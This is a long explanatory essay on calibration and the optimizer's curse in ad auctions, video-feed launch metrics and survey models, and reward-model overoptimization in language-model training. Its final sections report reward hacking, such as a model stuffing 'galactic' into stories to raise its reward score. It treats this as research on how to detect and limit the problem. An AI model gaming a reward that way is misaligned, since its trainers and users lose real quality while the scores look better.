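Calibrated predictions don't suffer from the optimizer's curse, provided the options come from the population on which the predictions were calibrated and the choice depends only on the scores. If ads with a score of 0.6 are clicked 60% of the time, and a score of 0.6 wins, the winner's expected click rate is 60%. In Fan's example, the only calibrated prediction the model can support is 0.5 for both ads. The prediction for the winner is then correct, and the platform learns that it has no reason to prefer either ad.

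Bell curves make it possible to calculate how far a calibrated prediction should lie from an unbiased one. Suppose true values V have a mean of m and a variance of σV², and the score is S = V + X, where the noise X has a mean of zero and a variance of σX². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of V given S is proportional to

exp(−(V − m)²/(2σV²) − (S − V)²/(2σX²)).

This is again a bell curve, so its average is at its peak, where the slope of the exponent is zero:

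(V − m)/σV² = (S − V)/σX².

Solving for V gives the calibrated estimate:

E[V | S] = m + k·(S − m), where k = σV²/(σV² + σX²).

The *shrinkage factor* k is the share of the scores' variance that comes from real differences. If true click rates average 5%, and the true rates and the noise both have a standard deviation of one percentage point, k is one half, and an ad that scores 8% has an expected click rate of 6.5%. For Smith and Winkler's three worthless options, σV is zero, so k is zero and every estimate becomes zero. The factor is the same at every score only because the true values and the noise are both normally distributed. With heavy-tailed noise, a very high score can need a much larger discount.

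### Correcting the price

Fan and colleagues prove a related theorem for models that put a weighted sum of an ad's features through an increasing function such as the sigmoid. The theorem assumes that the features follow a bell curve, but it allows the training ads to differ from the competing ads. Apart from a term inversely proportional to the number of training examples, the overestimate depends on how much the scores vary between ads beyond what the true rates explain. The share of ads selected affects the size of the overestimate, but not the discount that removes it.

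Their correction, *variance-adjusting debiasing*, estimates that discount by training the model twice with different random seeds. The disagreement between the two models on the same ads gives the noise variance, and the spread of one model's logits over all candidate ads gives the total variance. The method then moves every logit towards the average by the factor

λ = 1 − noise variance / total variance.

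If the total is σV² + σX², this equals k. The method needs no click data for the candidate ads. It doubles the compute needed for training but adds none when serving ads.

The researchers tested it with a click model from Meta on 15 million impressions from the advertising company Criteo, after removing some likely clicks from the test data to imitate a change in the mix of ads. The table gives the percentage by which predicted clicks exceeded actual clicks among the selected ads, averaged over 40 runs.

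| Method | Top 2% of ads | Top 10% of ads |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | +3.23% | +3.94% |
| Variance adjustment | −0.44% | −0.47% |
| Platt scaling, a standard calibration method | +1.60% | +1.80% |
| Platt scaling and variance adjustment | +0.86% | +0.91% |

In a simulation with a simpler model, the error for the top 2% fell from 8.55% to 0.06%. Platt scaling alone removed about half of the error on Criteo's data, as expected, because it uses labelled examples to correct the highest scores, which are too high. However, that correction is fitted to the old mix of ads.

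The adjustment corrected the total far better than the individual predictions. Among the top 2%, the expected calibration error fell only from 0.029 to 0.023. The method can't detect errors that come from the training data or the design of the network, because the predictions of two models that share a mistake also agree.

Sato (2024), in *Calibrating the Predictions for Top-N Recommendations*, calibrated recommendation models on all items and then measured the error on only each user's 20 highest-ranked items. In one test, the calibration error was 0.001 over all items but 0.070 in the top 20. Adding the variance adjustment increased calibration errors in almost all cases. The highest predictions were too high, but those in the middle range were too low, and a method that only lowers high scores makes the underestimates worse. Sato got better results by training separate calibrators for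 different ranks. For film ratings predicted by one standard model, the error in the top 20 was 0.036 with ordinary calibration, 0.325 with the variance adjustment added, and 0.017 with separate calibrators.

### When selection uses more than the score

The underestimates in Sato's experiment need not contradict the claim that calibrated scores stay calibrated after selection, because whether an item makes a user's top 20 also depends on that user's other scores. A modest score that makes the list of a user with few high scores may mean something different from the same score further down another user's list.

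*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that selecting ads by a cut-off on the score, or taking those with the highest scores, preserves calibration. It also proves that a filter breaks calibration if, among ads with the same score, it tends to keep better or worse ones. Suppose 1,000 ads have a score of 10%, and 100 of them are relevant to the search. If a filter with additional information keeps 200 ads, of which 40 are relevant, then 20% of the remaining ads are relevant, although their score is still 10%.

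In Microsoft's ad system, the error went in the opposite direction. Somani and colleagues studied a score for relevance, as judged by a fixed set of rules, because they could measure it even for ads that nobody saw. Between the model's scoring and the start of the auction, the calibration error rose from 1.6 to 7.8 percentage points in one region and from 1.9 to 8.1 in another. Nearly all of the increase came from filters, which kept ads that were less relevant than their scores suggested. Refitting the calibration on ads that had passed the filters reduced the error to 3.1 and 2.3 points. In a 20-day live test, the recalibrated system showed 3.1% and 9.2% fewer ads, the click-through rate rose by 1.0% and 2.0%, and revenue did not change significantly.

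Refitting also changes which ads appear, and McMahan and Muralidharan show that this can make calibration impossible. In one of their examples, a search engine shows every ad whose bid times predicted click rate is at least 1. Two ads have the same raw score, so they must get the same prediction. The first has a true click rate of 0.7 and a bid of 4, and the second has a rate of 0.1 and a bid of 2. At a prediction of 0.7, both appear, and the average click rate is 0.4. Lowering the prediction to 0.4 removes the second ad, and the observed rate rises to 0.7. Raising the prediction to 0.7 brings the second ad back. Any prediction high enough for an ad to appear is therefore miscalibrated on the ads shown. Roughly, the problem disappears if bids and searches contain no information about click rates beyond the score.

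Optimizers can also choose options that were rare in the past, where even a model calibrated on past data may be badly wrong. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a world where no assignment could raise overall employment. Accurate, calibrated models still predicted gains of around 60% from optimized assignments. The optimizer had picked combinations of person and city that were rare in the data and for which the models happened to overestimate employment. Ad platforms face a similar risk because they mostly learn from ads that won earlier auctions.

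### How much selection can gain

When calibration does hold for the options on offer, sharpness directly improves selection. The winner's expected true value equals its expected score, so choosing the highest score instead of choosing at random gains the expected highest score minus the average score. This gain is zero if all calibrated scores are equal. With normally distributed scores and ten independent options, it is 1.54 times σV·√k, the standard deviation of the calibrated scores.

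The table applies this to three models that score the same ten options, whose true values have a standard deviation of 1. The raw scores are unbiased, and the calibrated scores are the raw scores after shrinkage.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Spread of raw scores | Gain that raw scores predict | Spread of calibrated scores | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
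| 1 | 1.41 | 2.18 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 4.87 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The noisiest model has the sharpest raw scores and predicts the most clicks for the ads it selects, but those ads get the fewest. Calibration reverses the order of sharpness, and the spread of each model's scores then shows how much selecting with it improves the outcome it predicts. Even a perfect click model therefore can't show whether the clicks were valuable.

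Shrinkage doesn't change the actual gain in any row of the table. When every score has the same amount of noise, they all shrink by the same factor and keep their order. If the platform chooses by predicted click rate, or if all bids are equal, the correction then changes the price it offers but not its choice of ad. If bids differ, even equal shrinkage can change the winner. An ad with a bid of $1 and a prediction of 8% is worth 8 cents per showing, and beats one with a bid of $1.50 and a prediction of 5%, which is worth 7.5 cents. If shrinkage halves each prediction's distance from an average of 5%, the first ad drops to 6.5 cents while the second stays at 7.5 cents and wins.

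Unequal noise can change which ad should win even when bids are equal. Suppose true click rates average 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A long-running ad has a prediction of 2.6% with noise of 0.1 points, and a new ad has a prediction of 3.0% with noise of 1 point. The shrinkage factors are 0.96 and 0.20, so the calibrated predictions are 2.58% and 2.20%, and the long-running ad should win. If true rates had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the calibrated predictions would be 2.60% and 2.69%, and the new ad should win. The right choice therefore depends on how much true click rates vary across ads, which the platform has to estimate from other ads. Showing the new ad a few times may also be worthwhile even when its calibrated prediction is lower, because the click data would reduce the noise in its prediction for later auctions.

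## Video feeds: sensitive metrics and user surveys

A calibrated click model predicts clicks correctly, but the company behind a video feed mainly wants users to keep returning for months or years. It can't wait that long to judge each video or software change, so it relies on faster scores. Its ranking algorithm scores each video to decide what a user sees next. Its managers test each proposed change on a random sample of users for a week or two and launch the ones that score well. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) call the score for videos a "value function objective" and the score for changes a "launch objective" in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which summarizes a workshop with people from seven large platforms.

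Google's published work on launch objectives covers metrics that are sharp or accurate but seldom both. Meta's work on Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, covers ranking when the plentiful signals are unreliable and the more direct signal is scarce.

### Sensitivity and directionality

A company's *north star* metric is the long-term result it most wants to improve. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) studied a large recommendation system at Google whose north star was the number of daily active users. Most changes to a feed hardly affect this number within two weeks, because few people start or stop visiting over a slightly different ranking. Clicks and completed videos respond much more, but may have little to do with later visits.

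Zito and colleagues measured two properties of each metric. *Sensitivity* is the share of past experiments in which the metric showed a statistically significant effect. To test for an effect, they split users into about 100 groups, compared people with and without the change in each group, and divided the average difference by its standard error. They counted the effect as significant if the result was above about 2 or below about −2. A sensitive metric is therefore sharp relative to its noise. *Directionality* is how well a change's short-term effect on the metric agrees with its long-term effect on the north star. They measured this mainly as the correlation between the two effects across experiments. The experiments ran for 30 days, and they used the north star's average over the last seven days as its long-term value.

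Across 70 metrics and more than 300 experiments, more sensitive metrics tended to correlate less with the long-term north star. The north star's own short-term value had the lowest sensitivity and the highest correlation.

Some of that correlation probably comes from noise. If the group that receives a change happens to include more habitual users, its activity will be higher in both the first week and the fourth, even if the change does nothing. Suppose real effects make up 10% of the variance in the measured effects, and the noise has a correlation of 0.8 between the two periods. The measured effects would then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even if the real short-term and long-term effects were unrelated. The 10% figure is realistic, since Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, found 10.4% for the north star metric of the online retailer Zalando. Zito and colleagues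 acknowledge that it is hard to separate correlation between real effects from correlated noise with their measure, so the inverse relation may be weaker than it looks.

### Pareto optimal proxies

Zito and colleagues combine several metrics into one *proxy*, a weighted average whose weights are positive and add up to one. They first reverse the sign of any metric that should go down, such as the number of abandoned pages. A proxy is *Pareto optimal* if no other set of weights improves either sensitivity or correlation without lowering the other. A proxy with a sensitivity of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 is not Pareto optimal if another reaches 25% and 0.6. A proxy with 30% and 0.4 would not disqualify it, because that proxy has a lower correlation.

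The algorithm divides the range of sensitivity into 14 intervals and finds the weights with the highest correlation in each. This produces a short list of proxies, and the team uses its judgment to pick one. The proxies with high correlation put most of their weight on the short-term north star, while those with high sensitivity put most of it on metrics close to the change itself, such as whether a user found a satisfying video on the homepage.

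The team then tested its chosen proxy on more than 500 experiments from the following six months. The proxy was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star moved significantly, the proxy also did so in 72% of cases, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star. The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the long-term north star in these experiments, though it did in less than 1% of experiments in other analyses.

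Google published the ratio of the sensitivities but not the sensitivities themselves. No metric can be significant in more than 100% of experiments, so the ratio implies that the short-term north star was significant in at most 12% of them. A metric that never responded to anything would be significant in about 5% by chance. If the long-term value was about as insensitive as the north star, the proxy's perfect record on direction is based on at most about 60 of the 500 experiments.

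### Launch decisions as an optimizer

A company that launches whatever scores well is an optimizer, although a slow one. According to Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. Suppose a company launches the tenth of its proposed changes that score highest, and scores and true effects follow bell curves. The average long-term gain from a launched change, in standard deviations of the true effects, is then

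gain = 1.75 · ρ · √R,

where ρ is the correlation between the metric's true effect and the true long-term effect, and R is the share of the variance in the metric's measured effects that is real. The formula multiplies an accuracy term by a sharpness term, so a metric can make up for a weakness in one with strength in the other.

The table compares a perfectly accurate but noisy north star (ρ = 1, R = 0.1) with a less accurate but much less noisy proxy (ρ = 0.6, R = 0.75). The figures are invented, except for the north star's R, which is close to Zalando's.

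| Metric used for launches | Gain with the usual number of users | Gain with ten times as many users |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term north star | 0.55 | 1.27 |
| Proxy | 0.91 | 1.04 |

With the usual number of users, the proxy leads to better launches, as it would for any ρ above 0.37. With ten times as many users, most of the noise disappears and the north star is better. Zito and colleagues likewise advise trying larger, longer or better-targeted experiments before building a proxy.

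Choosing a proxy involves a similar trade-off. Companies often rank candidate proxies by how closely their measured effects have varied with those on the north star. Because both effects are measured on the same customers, they share chance errors, and several large platforms have developed ways to remove these. Provenzano shows that removing them can make the ranking less reliable. Suppose candidates A and B have true covariances with the north star of 1.0 and 0.8, and shared errors add 1.0 and 0.4. The measured covariances are then 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Removing the shared errors perfectly reduces the gap to 0.2, but the uncertainty from having few past experiments stays the same, so a team would need 16 times as many experiments to rank A above B as reliably as before.

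In a simulation that matched Zalando's archive of 262 experiments, the uncorrected method put 81.7% of pairs of candidate metrics in the right order, compared with 73.0% and 64.3% for two methods that removed the shared errors. The uncorrected method did well because, at Zalando, candidates with large shared errors also tended to track the north star metric closely. A video platform can't assume the same. Heavy users may click more and return more, while a change that promotes clickbait raises clicks and lowers return visits. In that case, the shared errors make clicks look like a better guide to return visits than they are, so removing the errors is right.

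### Effects that change sign after months

Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. At Netflix, for example, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. Participants also had trouble finding a better predictor of the north star metric's long-term value than its short-term value.

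This seems to contradict Google's results, but participants mostly judged a metric by whether it led to the same decision as the long-term result. An insensitive metric can do well on that test, because two non-significant results count as agreement. Google's proxy mainly helped detect effects that the short-term north star metric missed.

The exceptions matter more for video feeds than for most products, because participants named changes to content quality as one of the main cases where effects reverse. The examples below come from the two workshop papers.

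| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality scores, such as a clickbait score, from the ranking for a random group of users | Impressions up by about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |

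A manager who looked only at the early effects would have launched the first change and rejected the other two. Google's 30-day experiments are also too short to reveal reversals as slow as Facebook's. Zito and colleagues recommend checking proxies with a long-term *holdback*, a random group of users who receive none of the changes the company launched based on the proxy.

Such evidence takes patience to collect and act on. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Ravi Iyer, who had worked at Meta for about four and a half years, said in an interview that it was hard to persuade people that something that hurts their current metrics will be beneficial in two years.

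### Engagement and quality

Platforms rank mainly by predicted *engagement*, such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. This works by their own standards. When some users were given semi-chronological feeds in 2020, their time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. But many participants in the 2024 workshop had found that engagement was associated with low *quality*, a score that an item gets regardless of who sees it. Clickbait and spam have low quality. Participants generally believed that giving quality some weight in the ranking often increases *retention*, meaning more users keep coming back.

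The evidence on quality is mixed. In the same 2020 experiments, the semi-chronological feeds increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. However, the ordinary feeds already included quality scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of engagement.

Cunningham and colleagues also warn against estimating the relationship between engagement and quality from the items that users see. Suppose the two are unrelated among all videos, and a feed shows only videos whose engagement and quality scores have a high sum. A low-quality video then has to be very engaging to appear, so engagement and quality will be negatively correlated among the videos shown. Selection changes what a score indicates here, as it does with the filters in Microsoft's ad system.

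Ranking can also change the videos that people make. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for engagement and can invest in quality, in tricks such as clickbait, or in both. In equilibrium, higher-quality content also tends to use more tricks. A correlation that a platform measured before changing its ranking may therefore not hold afterwards.

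Measuring retention may eventually expose clickbait, but it doesn't correct every error in engagement metrics. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* distinguishes low-quality content from "sensitive" content, such as nudity, hate speech and partisan speech. Both are engaging, but low-quality content tends to drive users away, while sensitive content often attracts them. A company that switched from engagement to a perfect measure of retention would therefore have a reason to remove clickbait, but it would often still benefit from keeping hate speech.

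### A survey model for Facebook Reels

A like or a long watch is ambiguous, so some companies ask users directly, but they get few answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of the questionnaires. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, whereas every view has a watch time.

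In January 2026, Meta described how it surveys Facebook Reels viewers. The company asks a single question in randomly chosen viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. It collects thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for who was asked and who replied. It then reduces each answer to yes or no, which makes modelling easier and removes some noise, as coarse scales did for language-model rewards.

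Thousands of survey answers a day are too few to train a large ranking model from scratch, so Meta keeps its main ranking model and trains a small "perception layer" on top of it. The main model has already learned from abundant data to predict events such as likes and shares. The small layer takes these predictions as inputs, along with some features of the user and the video, and outputs the probability that the user would answer yes. It needs far fewer answers because it only has to learn how the predicted events relate to interest. It can score any video for any user, including people who have never answered a survey.

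Under this design, two videos with the same predicted events and the same features get the same score, even if users would answer the question very differently for each. The layer can correct the weight the ranking gives to a like, but it can't account for an aspect of interest that none of its inputs reflect.

Meta compared the model with its earlier rule of thumb for guessing users' interests. *Precision*, the share of predicted matches that users confirmed, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. *Recall*, the share of true matches that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. These three figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched the user's interests, and the table uses that share to convert the percentages into counts.

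| Per 1,000 surveyed videos | Earlier rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked as a match | 178 | 260 |
| Wrongly marked as a match | 191 | 151 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |

Labeling every video a mismatch would have been correct 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rule. The survey model is clearly more accurate, but more than a third of the videos it marks as matches are actually mismatches.

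In a live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. These are Meta's own figures, given without confidence intervals. Meta also reports better retention but doesn't say by how much. The improvement in ratings is expected from a model trained to predict them, so the engagement and retention results are more independent evidence.

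The survey score is only one of several inputs to the final ranking. A high score gives a video a modest boost, and a low one moves it down. Meta also uses the score earlier, when it gathers candidate videos for a user. The results therefore don't show what would happen to a feed that ranked by predicted survey answers alone.

Kuaishou's system keeps the survey signal separate during training so that behavioural data can't outweigh it. In a seven-day test on two parts of the service, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, dissatisfied ones fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about 0.5%. These gains are much smaller than those Meta reports for Reels, but the two companies may define and measure them differently.

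### Asking whether people will return

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and other Meta researchers tried to bring the survey question closer to the company's goal. Right after a video, they asked users of a large, unnamed social media platform how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and compared this question with two others, the interest question from Reels and "Was this video worth your time?".

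They tested the questions by training models to predict whether a user would come back the next day. The baseline model used 28 days of past activity, that day's activity and other facts about the user and the video. They then added one survey answer at a time. An AUC of 0.5 means random guessing, and an AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking of users.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | AUC for users with little history |
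|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Neither of the other questions improved the prediction significantly. The Reels survey could still be useful for retention, because better ranking of hundreds of videos may bring people back even if one answer about one video reveals little about whether someone returns the next day.

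It is also possible that the new question predicts return visits only because the answers describe the user. A person who visits every day may answer "very likely" after any video, good or bad, and such answers would be of little help in choosing videos. The baseline model accounts for past activity, which removes some of this effect but perhaps not all of it. Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that such confounding should be expected whenever a platform learns a proxy from observation alone.

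An experiment is a better test, and the researchers ran one for 14 days. They trained a simple model to predict a positive answer, leaving out neutral answers because including them made the model worse. If p is the predicted probability, the new ranking score is

old score + α, if p is above 0.76,
old score − β · (0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38,

and the old score otherwise, with α and β setting the strength of the two adjustments. The team chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosted videos would really get positive answers, and the lower one so that 60% of the demoted videos would get negative ones. Between the thresholds, the ranking ignores the prediction completely. This prevents small and unreliable differences from reordering the feed, and the fixed boost means that an extreme prediction counts no more than one of 0.77.

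| Outcome | Change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

Sessions per user, the measure of retention, changed the least, and the change was only just significant. Complaints fell far more. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results support using the survey as a signal of return visits over a short period but do not establish longer-run value to users.

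### How surveys mislead

Survey answers can also vary too little. Participants in the 2024 workshop said that when a scale runs from 1 to 5, nearly everyone picks one of the top two options. "Worth your time" sets a low bar, so it barely separates a decent video from an excellent one. YouTube has used a scale with one negative option and four positive ones, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", which lets viewers distinguish more finely among videos they liked.

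Answers also depend on wording. Participants often found significant differences between "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the second question because its answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If so, the answers aren't independent evidence that those measures are right.

Bias can also come from which views get a survey. Kuaishou shows its questionnaire only after someone has watched a video for at least seven seconds or half its length. People have then seen enough to judge, but the company gets no answers about videos that users reject immediately. A model trained on these answers may be calibrated for videos that people watch and far too optimistic about the rest. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this by showing their survey whether or not the user had skipped the video. *USM* (2024)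 describes a survey model that corrects for bias in the answers. After launch, the model reduced reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

The ranking uses predicted answers, which are less informative than real ones. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with users' actual answers. If these predictions are calibrated, their standard deviation is only a fifth of the answers' standard deviation. Part of the missing spread is random variation in how people respond, which no model could predict, but the rest is real differences between videos that the model doesn't capture. Accuracy also varied between topics such as cats and politics.

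An average can also hide harm to some users. *PROXIMA* (2026) points out that a metric can agree with the long-term result overall and still have the opposite sign in a particular group. A diet video may be fine for most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder, and a survey with a few thousand answers a day includes few such people.

### Whether retention is the true value

Google judged its proxies by daily active users, and Meta judged its survey models partly by retention. Retention may be close to the true value for a company, since revenue depends on it. Jonathan Stray, who took part in the 2024 workshop, told Hendrix there is a good argument that people who return to a product for months or years are getting something out of it.

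*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) describes a party guest who keeps eating from a bowl of chips while wishing to stop. A host who takes the eating as a preference will bring more chips and make matters worse. The paper applies this example to engagement, but return visits have the same problem, because someone can open an app every day out of a habit they would like to break. Longer experiments don't solve it, because they only measure the same behaviour more precisely.

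Companies could instead ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, but the answers hardly change when ranking does. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between users who got a major ranking change and a group held out from it for six months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move measures of well-being or political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations within one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 answers in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01.

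The inverse relation Zito and colleagues found between sensitivity and directionality may therefore extend beyond retention. Well-being is arguably closer than retention to what matters for users, but it is even less sensitive. A company that launches only changes with measurable gains will in practice optimize for retention, even if its managers care about both. The null results don't prove that feeds are harmless. A 1% average change can be a 10% change for a tenth of users, and experiments on individual viewers miss any effect that comes from changes in what publishers produce.

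Sensitive content can score well on engagement, retention and user surveys. Platforms hoped surveys would give them grounds to show less of it, but users often expressed fairly positive attitudes. Advertisers, regulators and employees still object to it. Cunningham writes that platforms therefore prefer to reduce such content indirectly, using other measures that correlate with it, and to justify the decision by citing retention or user preference.

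## What strong optimization does to errors in the highest scores

Launching the best tenth of a company's proposed changes is weak optimization compared with drawing 60,000 answers from a language model and keeping the one with the highest score. When selection is that strong, the result depends on the tiny share of outputs that the reward model scores highest. Errors in those scores can determine which answer is kept, even if they are too rare to matter in ordinary use.

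Most later work builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true value. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO, and tracked the gold score.

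The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves follow

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b·d),
PPO: gold score = d · (a − b·ln d),

where a and b are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 4, or n of about 150, and the whole gain disappears at a KL divergence of 16, or n of about 24 million.

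Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same gain or loss in score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the strength of optimizers. At a given KL distance, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

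Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline. With such errors, a fixed share of every increase in the proxy score is real, as with the ad predictions earlier, so the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

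### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as the true value. A correction for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

The problem persists in recent models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write stories that a preference reward model scored highly. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on an outside writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8 after 200 steps. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. When they trained the model as a clinical counselor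 instead, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true values of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest, so the most a policy can do is pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt. The highest of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln N). The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

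√(the smaller of ln M and K).

By this formula, adding data helps slowly. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40%, and doubling √(ln M) from its value at M = 1,000 would take a trillion comparisons. The theory also suggests that the largest useful n grows at a rate between √M and M.

The formula levels off but doesn't decline, because the reward model in the proof scores every response at its expected value given the data. A response that appears in no comparison gets an average score, so the optimizer doesn't favor it. Trained networks, however, give scores that are far too high to some responses unlike anything in their data.

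To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results rule out fast growth but barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, although √(ln M) fit significantly better for the larger proxies.

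### Hedging in best-of-n

Suppose a reward model ranks a policy's outputs perfectly, except that it places the worst 5% above all the others. Scores and true values are both spread evenly from 0 to 1. The model orders 90.5% of pairs correctly, more than most real reward models do. Choosing the highest-scoring of four outputs (best-of-4) raises the average true value from 0.50 to 0.66, because the four usually include none of the misplaced outputs. The average falls to 0.43 with best-of-16 and to 0.07 with best-of-64.

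*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a winner's curse and calls the best setting, here n = 4, the *hacking threshold*. It presents a theorem that, as n grows, the true value either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If it changes direction, engineers can locate the threshold by finding where the slope is zero.

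The paper states the theorem for any bounded true value, which is too general. Suppose an output's true value is 1 if its score is in the top 0.01% or between the 60th and 99th percentiles, and 0 otherwise. The average true value is then 0.39 for n = 1, 0.87 for n = 5, 0.10 for n = 1,000 and almost 1 for n = 100,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold if true value rises and then falls only once as the score increases. An engineer who isn't sure that true value follows this pattern should check more than one range of n.

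The paper's method, HedgeTune, finds the threshold using a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It can tune n or tune *soft best-of-n*, which draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). The choice is nearly random when λ is low and becomes ordinary best-of-n when λ is high. HedgeTune also works with a new variant that draws n from a Poisson distribution. For evenly spread scores, the KL divergence between this variant and the KL-penalized optimum with the same average reward is within 0.007 nats.

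In one test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between proxy and true scores for only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Once n reached about 50, soft best-of-n with the right λ had an average true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on preferences from a gold model, with 25% label noise in some runs. In the runs where ordinary best-of-n pushed the gold score past its peak and into decline, hedging kept it near the peak. Where a proxy conflicted with the gold model from the start, the best λ was zero, which leaves the policy unchanged.

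Hedging needs some true scores, and it mostly limits the damage from a bad ranking without correcting the ranking. In the example with the misplaced 5%, no value of n makes the selected outputs as good as best-of-4 with a perfect reward model, which would average 0.80.

### Scoring by a lower bound

Another approach lowers the score of each output according to how uncertain it is. The variance-aware reward models described earlier did this with a standard deviation learned from raters' disagreement. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead penalize answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network on the policy's typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward:

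cautious score = reward − λ · prediction error.

The main test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy, and the small network received only answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
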